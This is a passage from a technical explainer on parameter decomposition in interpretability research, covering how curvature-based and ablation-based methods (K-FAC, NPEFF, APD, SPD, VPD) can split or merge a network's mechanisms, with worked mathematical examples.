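# Fragmentation and merging of mechanisms in curvature-based parameter decomposition

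## What it means to split or merge a mechanism in a network's weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms a neural network has learned. Much of that branch studies activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Parameter decomposition instead works on the weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training, and writes them as a sum of parts. Each part should be one mechanism, a piece of the learned algorithm that the network uses on some inputs and not on others.

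A decomposition can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can split one mechanism across several parts, which is called fragmentation, or combine several unrelated mechanisms in one part, which is called merging. Both errors are hard to detect in a language model because nobody has a list of its true mechanisms to check against.

### Weights as a point in space

A network's weights are normally arranged in matrices. Joined end to end, the entries form one long vector, a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model for which this space has about 67 million dimensions. Training moves the point until the loss, a number for how bad the network's outputs are, becomes low.

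A small step away from the trained weights raises the loss steeply in some directions and leaves it unchanged in others, which are called flat directions. Curvature measures this steepness, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. At a minimum, a small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to identify every locally free direction as an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. The paper also replaces the training loss with a "behavioral loss", which compares the altered network's outputs with the original network's outputs, because two networks can have the same average training loss while computing different things.

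For networks that output probabilities, the Fisher matrix serves a similar purpose. It describes how far the predicted probabilities shift when the weights change slightly. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) computes one such matrix $F(x)$ for each input $x$. For each possible prediction, it takes the gradient of the log-probability and forms the outer product of that gradient with itself. It then averages these matrices, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to that prediction. When the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the output distribution shifts by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T F(x)\delta$. Computing $F(x)$ doesn't require the correct answer for $x$, because it uses only the network's own predictions.

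Each matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. For a model with 67 million weights, this is roughly 4.5 quadrillion entries, so every practical method either approximates the matrices or avoids them.

### Flat on one input, steep on another

Suppose a network has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Changing $w_2$ has no effect on the output for the input (1, 0), and changing $w_1$ has no effect for the input (0, 1). The output is therefore flat in the $w_2$ direction on the first input and steep on the second, which suggests that $w_2$ is a mechanism for the second input only.

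All the methods discussed here scale up this inference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in many neurons across several layers, but together they make up one direction in weight space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network relies on the fact, but on other inputs that part of the weights could be set to zero without changing the output. This can happen because the incoming activations have no component in the direction those weights read, or because the weights feed a neuron that stays at zero on that input.

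Earlier work on degeneracy looked at flatness over a whole dataset. With a squared-error behavioral loss, the Hessian is a sum of positive semidefinite terms, one per input, so a direction is flat overall only if it is flat on every input. This finds weights that never matter. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) extend the idea in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, reasoning that a network with many flat directions over all its data probably has additional ones over any subset of the data. These additional directions are useful for decomposition because they separate the mechanisms the network uses on that subset from those it doesn't.

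There is decent evidence that curvature tracks something functional in real models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) expressed weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter language model in directions ordered by average curvature, then deleted the flatter ones in three layers. Exact recitation of memorized training passages dropped from 99.9% to 3.4%, while scores on logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106% of their original level. Each memorized passage produces sharp curvature in its own direction, so these directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many inputs. Average curvature can therefore sort weights by how widely the network uses them, which is much coarser than isolating one mechanism.

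### What "curvature-based" covers

In the narrow sense, a curvature-based method factors Fisher matrices or loss gradients. Merullo and colleagues' split does this using an average over data. Matena and Raffel instead approximate each input's Fisher matrix as a weighted sum of matrices shared across inputs. Each shared matrix is built from a single direction in weight space. The sum for one input can include several directions, which suits a prediction with more than one influence.

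Chrisman and colleagues' method, L3D, factors gradients. At the trained weights, the behavioral loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. L3D therefore compares the output on each input with the output on another, randomly chosen input. The gradient of that difference shows which weight changes would push the two outputs together or apart. L3D learns a set of directions such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient for any one pair.

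For squared error, the curvature of the loss, which is a second derivative, can be approximated using only first derivatives. To leading order, the Hessian on one input is proportional to the sum of the outer products of each output's gradient with itself. From the gradients, we can therefore tell which weights move the output and approximately which directions in weight space curve the loss.

The broad sense takes in methods that test flatness by other means:

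- Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), from Braun and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input.
- Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced in a paper of that name, shrinks parts by random amounts and checks whether the output holds.
- Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, April 2026), from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds shrinkages that an optimizer picks to do as much damage as possible.

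None of these three methods computes a Hessian. SPD and VPD train an auxiliary network to predict, for each input, how much of each part must be kept. This number, called the causal importance, ranges from 0 for a part that can be removed entirely to 1 for a part that must be kept whole.

Changing a weight slightly and removing it can give different estimates of how much it matters. The 2024 paper on degeneracy uses a loss of the form $c^2w^2 + w^4$ to show how flatness depends on scale. With $c = 0.01$, the curvature at zero predicts that a step of size 1 will raise the loss by 0.0001, but the actual increase is 1.0001. Sharkey, one of APD's designers, describes a similar problem in his interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. His example comes from attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on. An attention pattern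 can be so firmly fixed on one word that small weight changes barely affect it, even though a large change would break it. A gradient-based measure would make the weights involved look inactive. This weakness is one reason SPD replaced attributions with ablation, meaning partial or complete removal. It also means that "flat" does not always mean the same thing for a method that tests small weight changes as for one that tests large ones.

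### Components, subcomponents and four criteria

A component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights that a method proposes as one mechanism. Storing one takes as much memory as the whole network, and APD had to store many. SPD and VPD therefore learn smaller pieces, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, written $U_c V_c^T$. Its output is $U_c$ scaled by the dot product of $V_c$ and the incoming activations. Researchers can later group subcomponents into full components.

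A matrix can be split into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. This matters because networks seem to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. An earlier loss-landscape technique from Apollo Research did not allow for superposition. It found sensible circuits in a toy model of modular addition, but no modules or interpretable features in the language model GPT2-small.

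A good set of components meets three criteria. The first is parameter faithfulness: the components must add up to the original weights. The second is minimality: the network should need as few components as possible on each input. A single component equal to the entire network would meet both, so the third criterion is simplicity: each component should contain as little computational machinery as possible. The usual proxy for simplicity is rank, the number of independent directions a matrix reads and writes. The VPD paper acknowledges that there is not yet a principled measure of simplicity.

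Mechanistic faithfulness is the fourth criterion and the least obvious. It requires the output to be preserved when any combination of the components counted as unused is wholly or partly removed. The two-weight network shows why every combination matters. With $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = -3$ and input (1, 1), the output is 0. Removing both weights leaves it at 0, so that test alone can't show that either weight was in use. Removing only one changes the output to 3 or −3, which shows that both weights were active and cancelling each other.

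This criterion also rules out a kind of needless splitting that parameter faithfulness allows. Braun and colleagues expected faithfulness to prevent such splitting, since a method cannot keep adding components without spoiling the sum. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the VPD paper, describe a counterexample with one component for every training input. Each component produces the right output on its own input and counts as unused on all others. A final component, which is never used, equals whatever the sum still lacks. The weights add up, each input needs only one component, and every output is correct, but the decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails as soon as some of the supposedly unused components stay switched on, because they interfere with the output.

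The criteria trade off against each other, as the SPD paper notes, so the researcher has to decide how much each one counts. That decision partly determines where a method draws the boundary between two mechanisms.

### Fragmentation and merging in a parts list

Filan suggests the analogy of a car, which can illustrate both splitting and merging. Someone could try to list a car's parts purely by driving it and disconnecting things. The brakes belong on the list as one part because nobody would notice if they were missing on a stretch of road without braking.

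Fragmentation divides one mechanism among several components that have no separate role. For example, the list might have separate entries for "brakes on wet roads", "brakes on dry roads" and "brakes on hills", all describing the same pads and discs. Merging combines two or more unrelated mechanisms in one component, as in a single entry for "brakes and headlights".

Filan worried about the steering wheel and the speedometer. Both are active whenever the car is running, so a list that joins them is one entry shorter and no more complicated than one that keeps them apart. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the aim is only to get from A to B, and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it doesn't change the trip. Filan added that a mechanic's test bench would separate the two parts even if ordinary driving did not. So some merges come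 from a lack of varied inputs, and no change to the method would fix them. A merge of brakes and headlights is different because an ordinary week of driving contains all the evidence needed to tell them apart.

The VPD team saw signs of merging even in rank-one subcomponents, the simplest pieces. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when they pointed strongly against it. Apollo Research also acknowledged "mechanism mixing" in APD's toy results. Fragmentation resembles feature splitting, a well-known problem in sparse dictionaries, which describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. As the dictionary grows, broad features break up into narrower ones.

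### When two pieces are fine

Some splitting is harmless, as long as someone groups the pieces afterwards. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Suppose a network gets from today to tomorrow by rotating that circle by one seventh of a turn. The rotation acts on a plane, so its matrix has rank two, and a method that only has rank-one pieces must use two of them. Infinitely many pairs add up to this matrix, and none is more correct than another. The network uses both pieces whenever it uses the rotation, and adding them together recovers the mechanism.

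Splitting the rotation into seven pieces, one per day, each reading its own day and writing the next, would be harmful fragmentation, because the network contains one rotation and not seven separate rules. This split would look simpler than the pair because only one piece would need to be active at a time instead of two. Ablation reveals the difference, since switching on all seven pieces at full strength would make the output three and a half times too large, while the pair adds up to the correct rotation.

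The number of pieces is a poor guide to whether a mechanism has been split harmfully. It is a warning sign when several pieces perform the same operation on different inputs. Pieces that are always active together and sum to one operation are generally harmless, though removing two rank-one pieces independently is a harsher test than removing one rank-two component as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues say in the VPD paper that they do not know whether this causes real trouble.

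### Why a verdict needs a reference

Inspecting a component alone rarely shows whether it is a fragment or a merge. Braun and colleagues mention a component that responds to both cats and cars. It is a merge if the network handles cats and cars with separate mechanisms, but if the network has a single mechanism for "cat or car", the component is correct even though it looks like a merge.

The same doubt arises with apparent fragments. In one attention layer of the VPD model, one subcomponent responds to the word "it", and another responds to words such as "there" and "it" that tend to come before a form of "to be". Both interact with the same third subcomponent, and the VPD paper reports that their roles mostly overlap. They could be two halves of one mechanism or two mechanisms that happen to overlap, and the words they respond to are not enough to tell which.

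One possible reference is a known algorithm. In toy networks, researchers know what the network should be computing and can compare the components with that. This comparison is not fully independent, because Sharkey told Filan that the APD team chose the number of active parts by searching for values that gave the known answer. Success therefore shows that the method can reach the right decomposition, but is weaker evidence that it would do so without that help. Sharkey was also undecided on whether natural networks have a ground truth or only a shortest and simplest explanation that people should prefer.

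When the network's algorithm is unknown, researchers can repeat the decomposition with a different random start or a larger capacity (the number of pieces the method may use) and check whether they find the same mechanisms. If the number of pieces in use keeps growing with capacity, fragmentation is a likely reason. Stable results are evidence against splitting but much weaker evidence against merging, because two runs with the same objective can make the same merge.

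The remaining option is a causal test, in which the researcher changes the weights along a component and checks which outputs get worse. Matena and Raffel do this to check that a direction matters mainly on the inputs their method assigned to it. If removing either of two components damages the same outputs on the same inputs, they may be fragments of one mechanism. If removing one component damages unrelated outputs on separate sets of inputs, it may be a merge of several mechanisms. The test can only separate mechanisms whose effects differ on some input the researcher has tried.

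## Mathematical analysis: why averaged curvature mixes mechanisms

Averaging the curvature matrix over the data and taking its eigenvectors is a simple way to look for mechanisms, but the eigenvectors need not match any of the directions that went into the average, even with only two mechanisms. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the average curvature along that direction. The worked examples in this section are this reference's own calculations, not results from the papers.

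### Two mechanisms 60 degrees apart

Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, and uses each on half of its inputs, never both at once. On A inputs, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the unit vector $g_A$. On B inputs it is the unit vector $g_B$, 60 degrees away, so $g_A \cdot g_B = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The curvature matrix is $g_A g_A^T$ on an A input and $g_B g_B^T$ on a B input, and the average is

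$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_A g_A^T + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_B g_B^T .$$

Multiplying $M$ by the sum and by the difference of the two gradients gives

$$M(g_A + g_B) = 0.75\,(g_A + g_B), \qquad M(g_A - g_B) = 0.25\,(g_A - g_B).$$

The eigenvectors are therefore the sum and difference of $g_A$ and $g_B$, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. A method that used these eigenvectors as its components would merge A and B in each one. It would also split each mechanism across both components, since $g_A$ is half the sum plus half the difference.

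A good component should be flat on the inputs that don't use it. The curvature along a unit step is the squared dot product of the step with the gradient:

| Direction of the step | Curvature on A inputs | Curvature on B inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (first eigenvector) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference (second eigenvector) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Along $g_A$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Perpendicular to $g_B$ | 0.75 | 0 |

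Neither eigenvector is flat on any input, and each affects both mechanisms equally. A direction perpendicular to $g_B$ alters only A, but the averaged matrix doesn't single it out.

Unequal use helps only partly. If the network uses A on 90% of inputs and B on 10%, the first eigenvector moves to within 3 degrees of $g_A$, and the curvature along the second becomes almost zero on A inputs. However, the curvature along the first eigenvector is still 0.30 on B inputs, so the component that resembles A still disturbs B.

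No other way of factoring $M$ would fix this, because different networks can have the same average. For example, a second network could have two perpendicular mechanisms, one along the sum direction above and used on three quarters of the inputs, the other along the difference direction and used on one quarter. Its averaged matrix would also be $M$. The eigenvectors of $M$ match the second network's mechanisms but not the first's, and $M$ alone doesn't determine which network it came from.

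### When curvatures tie

Averaging curvature can also mix perpendicular mechanisms. If A and B are at right angles and the network uses them equally often, both eigenvalues are 0.5. Every direction in the plane of $g_A$ and $g_B$ then has the same average curvature, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane are valid eigenvectors. A pair rotated 45 degrees from the true one fits equally well, and each of its vectors mixes A and B equally.

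Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near ties are almost as bad. Suppose the network uses A on 51% of inputs and B on 49%. With perfect data, the eigenvectors are the true directions, but an error of 0.01 in the matrix's off-diagonal entries, which a finite sample could easily produce, rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees.

Eigenvectors also limit the number of components, because an orthogonal basis cannot have more members than the space has dimensions. If three mechanisms lie in the same plane, 60 degrees apart, and the network uses each on a third of its inputs, the averaged matrix is the same as for two perpendicular mechanisms used equally. Its eigenvectors can supply only two components. This limit is loose in the space of all weights but much tighter within one layer, where the layer's width sets the number of dimensions available for the directions a weight matrix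 reads. With superposition, a network may use more directions than that.

### The local interaction basis

Apollo Research's 2024 work ran into these limits. In the theory paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues identified three reasons a network has free directions. The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, the gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent, or several ReLU neurons (which output zero whenever their input is negative) may switch on for exactly the same inputs. They argued that a description of the network without this freedom would probably be easier to interpret. But all three conditions concern the dataset as a whole. Removing the free directions leaves a smaller space to study, but it doesn't show how to divide that space into separate mechanisms.

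The practical follow-up chooses a set of axes for that smaller space. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, work backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

1. They find the principal components of the layer's activations, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. They drop the ones that barely vary and rescale the others to equal variance.
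2. On every datapoint $x$, they compute the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix of how strongly each direction in this layer affects each feature in the next.
3. They stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and rotate the activations to align with its right singular vectors.

Those singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $\sum_x J(x)^T J(x)$. The method works with activations instead of weights, but this matrix is still a sum over the data, so overlapping or tied directions can mix in the same way. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions between layers for a single datapoint, but are only a guess for a whole dataset.

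The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a clean direction should mostly carry one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues counted the leading directions in which a single frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The new basis had 74 across the five networks, compared with 68 for ordinary principal components. One network accounted for the whole advantage, with 13 compared with 5, while the other four had 61 in total compared with 63 for principal components. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. In the middle layer it included 3 of them, compared with around 14 for principal components. An attempt to sort the directions into modules by frequency worked on a hand-picked network but not reliably on the others.

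The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. In every layer of all five networks, the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components to preserve accuracy. Principal components spread the distinction between animals and vehicles over several directions, while the new basis isolated a single direction that separated them almost as well as the whole network, scoring 0.932 against 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the true animal or vehicle label to correct the activation along this single direction raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

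This success fits the arithmetic above. The animal–vehicle distinction matters for every picture and outweighs the network's other computations, so its eigenvalue should be well separated from the others. These same properties make it unlike the mechanisms that parameter decomposition is meant to find.

On GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, and the researchers could make little sense of a random selection of the rest. They could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between layers before the loss rose by 0.1, but the same was true of principal components. They suspect that the method failed because it assumed no more features than dimensions. That is plausible, but averaging over the data could have caused the failure by itself, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

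### What the K-FAC edit separates

In their memorization experiment, Merullo and colleagues apply averaged curvature to a much larger model, using K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). For each weight matrix $W$, K-FAC uses the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^T]$, from the activations $a$ entering the matrix, and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T]$, from the gradients $g$ at its output. It approximates the Fisher matrix for $W$ by the Kronecker product $G \otimes A$, whose entries are all the products of an entry of $G$ with an entry of $A$.

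Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a direction that $W$ can read from its input, and each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a direction that it can write to its output. Each pair forms a rank-one piece $u_i v_j^T$, whose estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues rewrote $W$ as a weighted sum of these pieces and ranked them by curvature. They kept the top-ranked pieces that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

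These pieces have the same form as the subcomponents of SPD and VPD, but K-FAC also mixes mechanisms by averaging the reading and writing sides separately. Suppose mechanism A reads $a_1$ and writes $g_1$, mechanism B reads $a_2$ and writes $g_2$, and each is used half the time, with $a_1$ perpendicular to $a_2$ and $g_1$ perpendicular to $g_2$. The true curvature is 0.5 for each of the pairs $(g_1, a_1)$ and $(g_2, a_2)$, and zero for the crossed pairs. K-FAC assigns 0.25 to all four pairs, so half of the estimated curvature belongs to connections that the network never uses.

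The edit affected some kinds of task much more than others. Performance on logical reasoning hardly changed, and the edited model kept 93% to 99% of its accuracy on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74% to 86% when it had to recall the facts itself, 66% to 74% on mathematics, and 3% to 16% on reciting memorized text. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among recalled facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It dropped by 78% on which person runs which company, but stayed almost the same on some of the most common relations.

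Averaged curvature may not be the only way to find narrowly used weights. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut recitation of training passages to 3.0%, against 3.4% for K-FAC, and recitation of historical quotations to 17.5%, against 16.1%. K-FAC's advantage on quotations was larger in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it cut recitation to 27.7%, against 39.6% for deleting singular values.

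None of this is evidence that a single K-FAC piece is a mechanism. The edited matrix is the projection of $W$ onto the space spanned by the kept pieces. Rotating the kept pieces among themselves, or the deleted pieces among themselves, would give the same edited matrix and therefore the same score on every benchmark. The experiment tests the division between steep and flat pieces, and its result would have been the same if every individual piece were a meaningless mixture.

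The pieces are probably least meaningful at the flat end, where the narrow mechanisms should be. Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of separate memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but strictly speaking they can't, because each input contributes a positive semidefinite matrix. If a thousand memorized passages each have their own direction, perpendicular to the others and with a curvature of 1 on that passage, and each passage is one input in a million, then all thousand directions have an average curvature of one millionth, so any rotation of them fits equally well. Merullo and colleagues also caution that estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, and that some flat directions could belong to precise, sophisticated mechanisms instead of memorized text.

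### Keeping the inputs separate

The mechanisms in the two-mechanism example are easy to recover without averaging. The matrix for an A input is $g_A g_A^T$, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $g_A$, regardless of the 60-degree angle between $g_A$ and $g_B$.

Inputs that use both mechanisms are harder. Their matrices have the form $a\,g_A g_A^T + b\,g_B g_B^T$, and the eigenvectors of one such matrix are as mixed as those of the average. But if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ varies between inputs, the inputs together still determine the directions of $g_A$ and $g_B$. Every matrix is a combination of the same two rank-one matrices, and no other combination of them has rank one, because the determinant in the plane is $0.75ab$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is. If the ratio never varies, as with the steering wheel and the speedometer, every input gives the same matrix up to scale,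 and curvature can't distinguish A from B.

With three mechanisms in the plane, variation between inputs is not enough to identify them. Their three matrices span all symmetric two-by-two matrices, so almost any other three directions could reproduce the same data if their weights can be positive or negative. A preference for sparsity, meaning few active components per input, resolves this ambiguity as long as some inputs use only one mechanism, because only the true direction can reproduce such an input's matrix by itself.

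A researcher who already knew which inputs used a mechanism could average the curvature over only those inputs. Braun and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, which starts from a chosen subset of the data, and contrast it with APD, which has to find the subsets itself. L3D, from Chrisman and colleagues, gets per-input information by factoring gradients, and later methods get it from ablation.

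While averaging tends to merge mechanisms, per-input data makes it easy for a method with a large capacity to fragment them. With as many components as inputs, the method could rebuild every rank-one matrix perfectly by learning a lookup table like the one described earlier.

### Factoring one matrix per input

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, put the per-input approach into practice. The name stands for Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization. Given the Fisher matrix $F_i$ for each input, the version closest to the examples above solves

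$$\min_{W,\,g}\ \sum_i \Big\| F_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r} W_{ij}\, g_j g_j^T \Big\|^2, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0 .$$

Here $g_j$ is the direction for component $j$, $W_{ij}$ is how strongly it is used on input $i$, and $r$ is the number of components, which the researcher fixes in advance. The directions need not be perpendicular, so they can overlap. The objective has no separate penalty for using many components on one input, but the ban on negative weights discourages this somewhat because components can't cancel each other out.

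Matena and Raffel used 512 components for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 512 for an image classifier and 256 for a model that detects duplicate questions. To make the computation feasible, they kept only the largest 0.02% of the entries in the gradient data for each sentence-pair input, so the method was fitting a rough approximation of the curvature.

Matena and Raffel's best test for splitting and merging used a transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer was known. The program evaluates simplified sentence pairs such as "All cows eat grass" and "Some bovines eat plants". They counted a component as a match if the 128 inputs that used it most all shared a concept from the program. When they used 32 components, 30 matched, but only 92 matched when they used 128.

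Their breakdown also allows a rough count of duplicates. The program compares words with each of the 23 possible items separately, so one component per item would be reasonable. In the run with 32 components, 5 were tuned to a particular item as the object of the second sentence. In the run with 128, there were 34, so at least 11 must repeat an item that another component covers. Some of these repeats may be legitimate, since many components responded to a combination of concepts, such as a certain object together with "all". Even so, the increase from 5 to 34 suggests that the count depended more on the chosen capacity than on the program.

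The same thing happened in the sentence-pair model, where the right answer is unknown. As Matena and Raffel raised the number of components from 32 to 128 to 512, broad components broke up into narrower ones. For example, one that responded to contradictory words was replaced by separate components for colors and for "cat" versus "dog".

Matena and Raffel checked each component by moving the weights along $g_j$ and measuring whether the predictions changed more on that component's top inputs than on random ones. In the sentence-pair model, the change was typically 7.6 times as large on the top inputs. This shows that the directions matter for those inputs, but it is a weak test for duplicates. Before each step, they removed the direction's overlap with other components only where the cosine similarity was below 0.35. A step along one component would therefore also move the weights along any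 near-copy of it, and the score would not reveal the duplicate. Even mechanisms 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, would not be separated.

A later version of the paper adds repeated runs on a small language model, SmolLM2-360M. Matena and Raffel paired components from runs with different random starts and compared how strongly each input used them, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity fell from 0.83 with 32 components to 0.61 with 512 for judging the sentiment of film reviews, but only from 0.85 to 0.81 for a task with 151 possible answers. They suggest that the simpler sentiment task has fewer major factors, so additional components pick up minor, noisier ones.

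The splits can become very fine. In a task of sorting questions by topic, one component responds strongly to "What is your favorite Coldplay Song?" but not at all to "What is your favorite song?", which other components handle. Matena and Raffel think it may act as a fallback for questions that have no more specialized component. If so, the inputs it covers depend partly on which other components the run produced.

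## How the terms of the objective reward splitting or merging

NPEFF has no term that penalizes using more components, so the number of components Matena and Raffel chose largely determined how finely it divided a network. APD, SPD and VPD all penalize extra components in some way. These three methods train their components by minimizing a loss with several terms, and the same term can discourage one kind of splitting while encouraging another. The numerical examples in this section are this reference's own calculations unless attributed to a paper.

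### APD: a fixed number of active components

APD has one loss for each of its three criteria. For parameter faithfulness, Braun and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the original weights $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components $P_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c\Big).$$

For minimality, APD estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output on an input $x$. It adds up only the $k$ components with the largest contributions, which gives a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and penalizes any difference $D$ between the two outputs:

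$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big).$$

In the experiments, $k$ was a budget for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more components than others.

For simplicity, the ideal penalty would be the total rank of the active components' matrices. But rank is a whole number, and gradient descent can't lower it gradually. APD instead takes the singular values $\lambda$ of each matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and raises them to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. This is a Schatten norm:

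$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, $l$ runs over the weight matrices and $m$ over the singular values.

The weight error does not depend on how the sum is divided among components. It is zero for a single component that holds the whole network and for a thousand fragments that add up to the same weights.

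The effect of the minimality loss depends on $k$. Suppose the network uses three mechanisms on a typical input. If $k$ allows only two components, the method must merge two mechanisms into one component to reproduce the output. If $k$ allows six, the loss does not penalize using three extra components, so a mechanism can split across several. The right value lies between these, but as Bushnaq and colleagues note in the SPD paper, nobody would normally know it in advance for a realistic model.

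The simplicity loss discourages both splitting and merging. Because $p$ is below 1, cutting a mechanism into pieces that are always active together increases the loss. With $p = 0.5$, a rank-one mechanism with a singular value of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while four equal quarters of it add $4 \times 0.25^{0.5} = 2$. Merging usually increases the loss too. As separate components, two perpendicular mechanisms of this size each add 1 on inputs that use them, but a single component containing both adds 2 on every input that uses either.

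The simplicity loss also falls when a component just shrinks, and the SPD paper points out that this conflicts with minimizing the weight error. If the components point in the right directions but are too small, their sum falls short of the original weights and other components have to make up the difference. A little of each mechanism then ends up in components that belong to other mechanisms, which is a mild form of splitting and merging at once.

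### SPD: random masks and a price for importance

SPD drops both $k$ and the simplicity loss. Its subcomponents have rank one by construction, and its auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ for each one. SPD then runs the network with every subcomponent scaled by an ablation mask

$$m_c(x, r) = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1).$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 can get any mask from 0 to 1. The masked weights are $W'(x,r) = \sum_c m_c(x,r)\, U_c V_c^T$. Alongside the same weight error as in APD, the two main losses are

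$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} = D\big(f(x|W'(x,r)),\, f(x|W)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p .$$

One random draw of $r$ per training step was enough in practice. SPD also has a version of the reconstruction loss that masks one layer at a time, because masking every layer at once gives a noisy training signal.

The importance loss penalizes cutting a mechanism into pieces that the network needs together. The SPD paper contrasts this with sparse dictionaries, where a penalty with $p = 2$ would encourage such cuts, because one activation of 1 has a penalty of 1 but two activations of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5. Under the importance loss, if a subcomponent is split and the network needs both halves, each half has an importance close to 1, so the penalty rises from 1 to about 2.

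The importance loss also breaks the ties that made averaged curvature ambiguous. Suppose a matrix contains two perpendicular rank-one mechanisms of equal strength, each used on different inputs. A pair of pieces rotated by 45 degrees adds up to the same matrix. But each input needs both rotated pieces, which gives an importance loss of 2, and only one of the true pieces, which gives a loss of 1.

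However, the same loss encourages splitting when narrower pieces would allow fewer to be active at a time. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an explanatory post on SPD, gives an example similar to the seven-piece rotation. A two-by-two identity matrix passes a two-dimensional activation on unchanged, and every input needs both of its rank-one pieces. An incorrect decomposition replaces them with a ring of pieces, each copying only the activations that point in its own direction, which halves the importance penalty. The ring doesn't add up to the identity matrix, but "filler" pieces that are never active can supply the difference. The post explains that this decomposition shifts some of the computation to the auxiliary network, which picks the right piece for each input.

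Some splitting in SPD came from an implementation detail. In a toy network, setting the weight of the importance loss too high produced spurious extra subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found in the VPD paper that this happened largely because SPD allowed masks to fall slightly below zero. When they prevented negative masks, most of the splitting disappeared.

### Lookup tables and surplus copies

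The lookup table from the VPD paper, which has one component $\theta_x$ for each training input $x$, is an extreme case of the ring's trick. Its filler, the never-used component $\theta - \sum_x \theta_x$, makes the components sum to $\theta$. If each mask equals the importance, $m_c = g_c$, the output is perfect because the masks remove all unused components. Yet someone could construct all the $\theta_x$ without looking inside the original network.

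The danger also arises in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on masks equal to the importances makes it trivial to get almost perfect reconstruction, so they measure this kind of reconstruction but leave it out of the VPD loss.

A smaller example shows how much protection random masks give. Suppose a mechanism contributes 1 to the output. A decomposition contains $N$ full copies of it, plus a residual equal to $-(N-1)$ copies, so the total is one copy, as it should be. On a given input, one copy has importance 1, while the other copies and the residual have importance 0. Masking by importance alone leaves the one important copy and gives the correct output of 1. With random masks, the output is

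$$y = 1 + \sum_{i=2}^{N} r_i - (N-1)\, r_\Delta .$$

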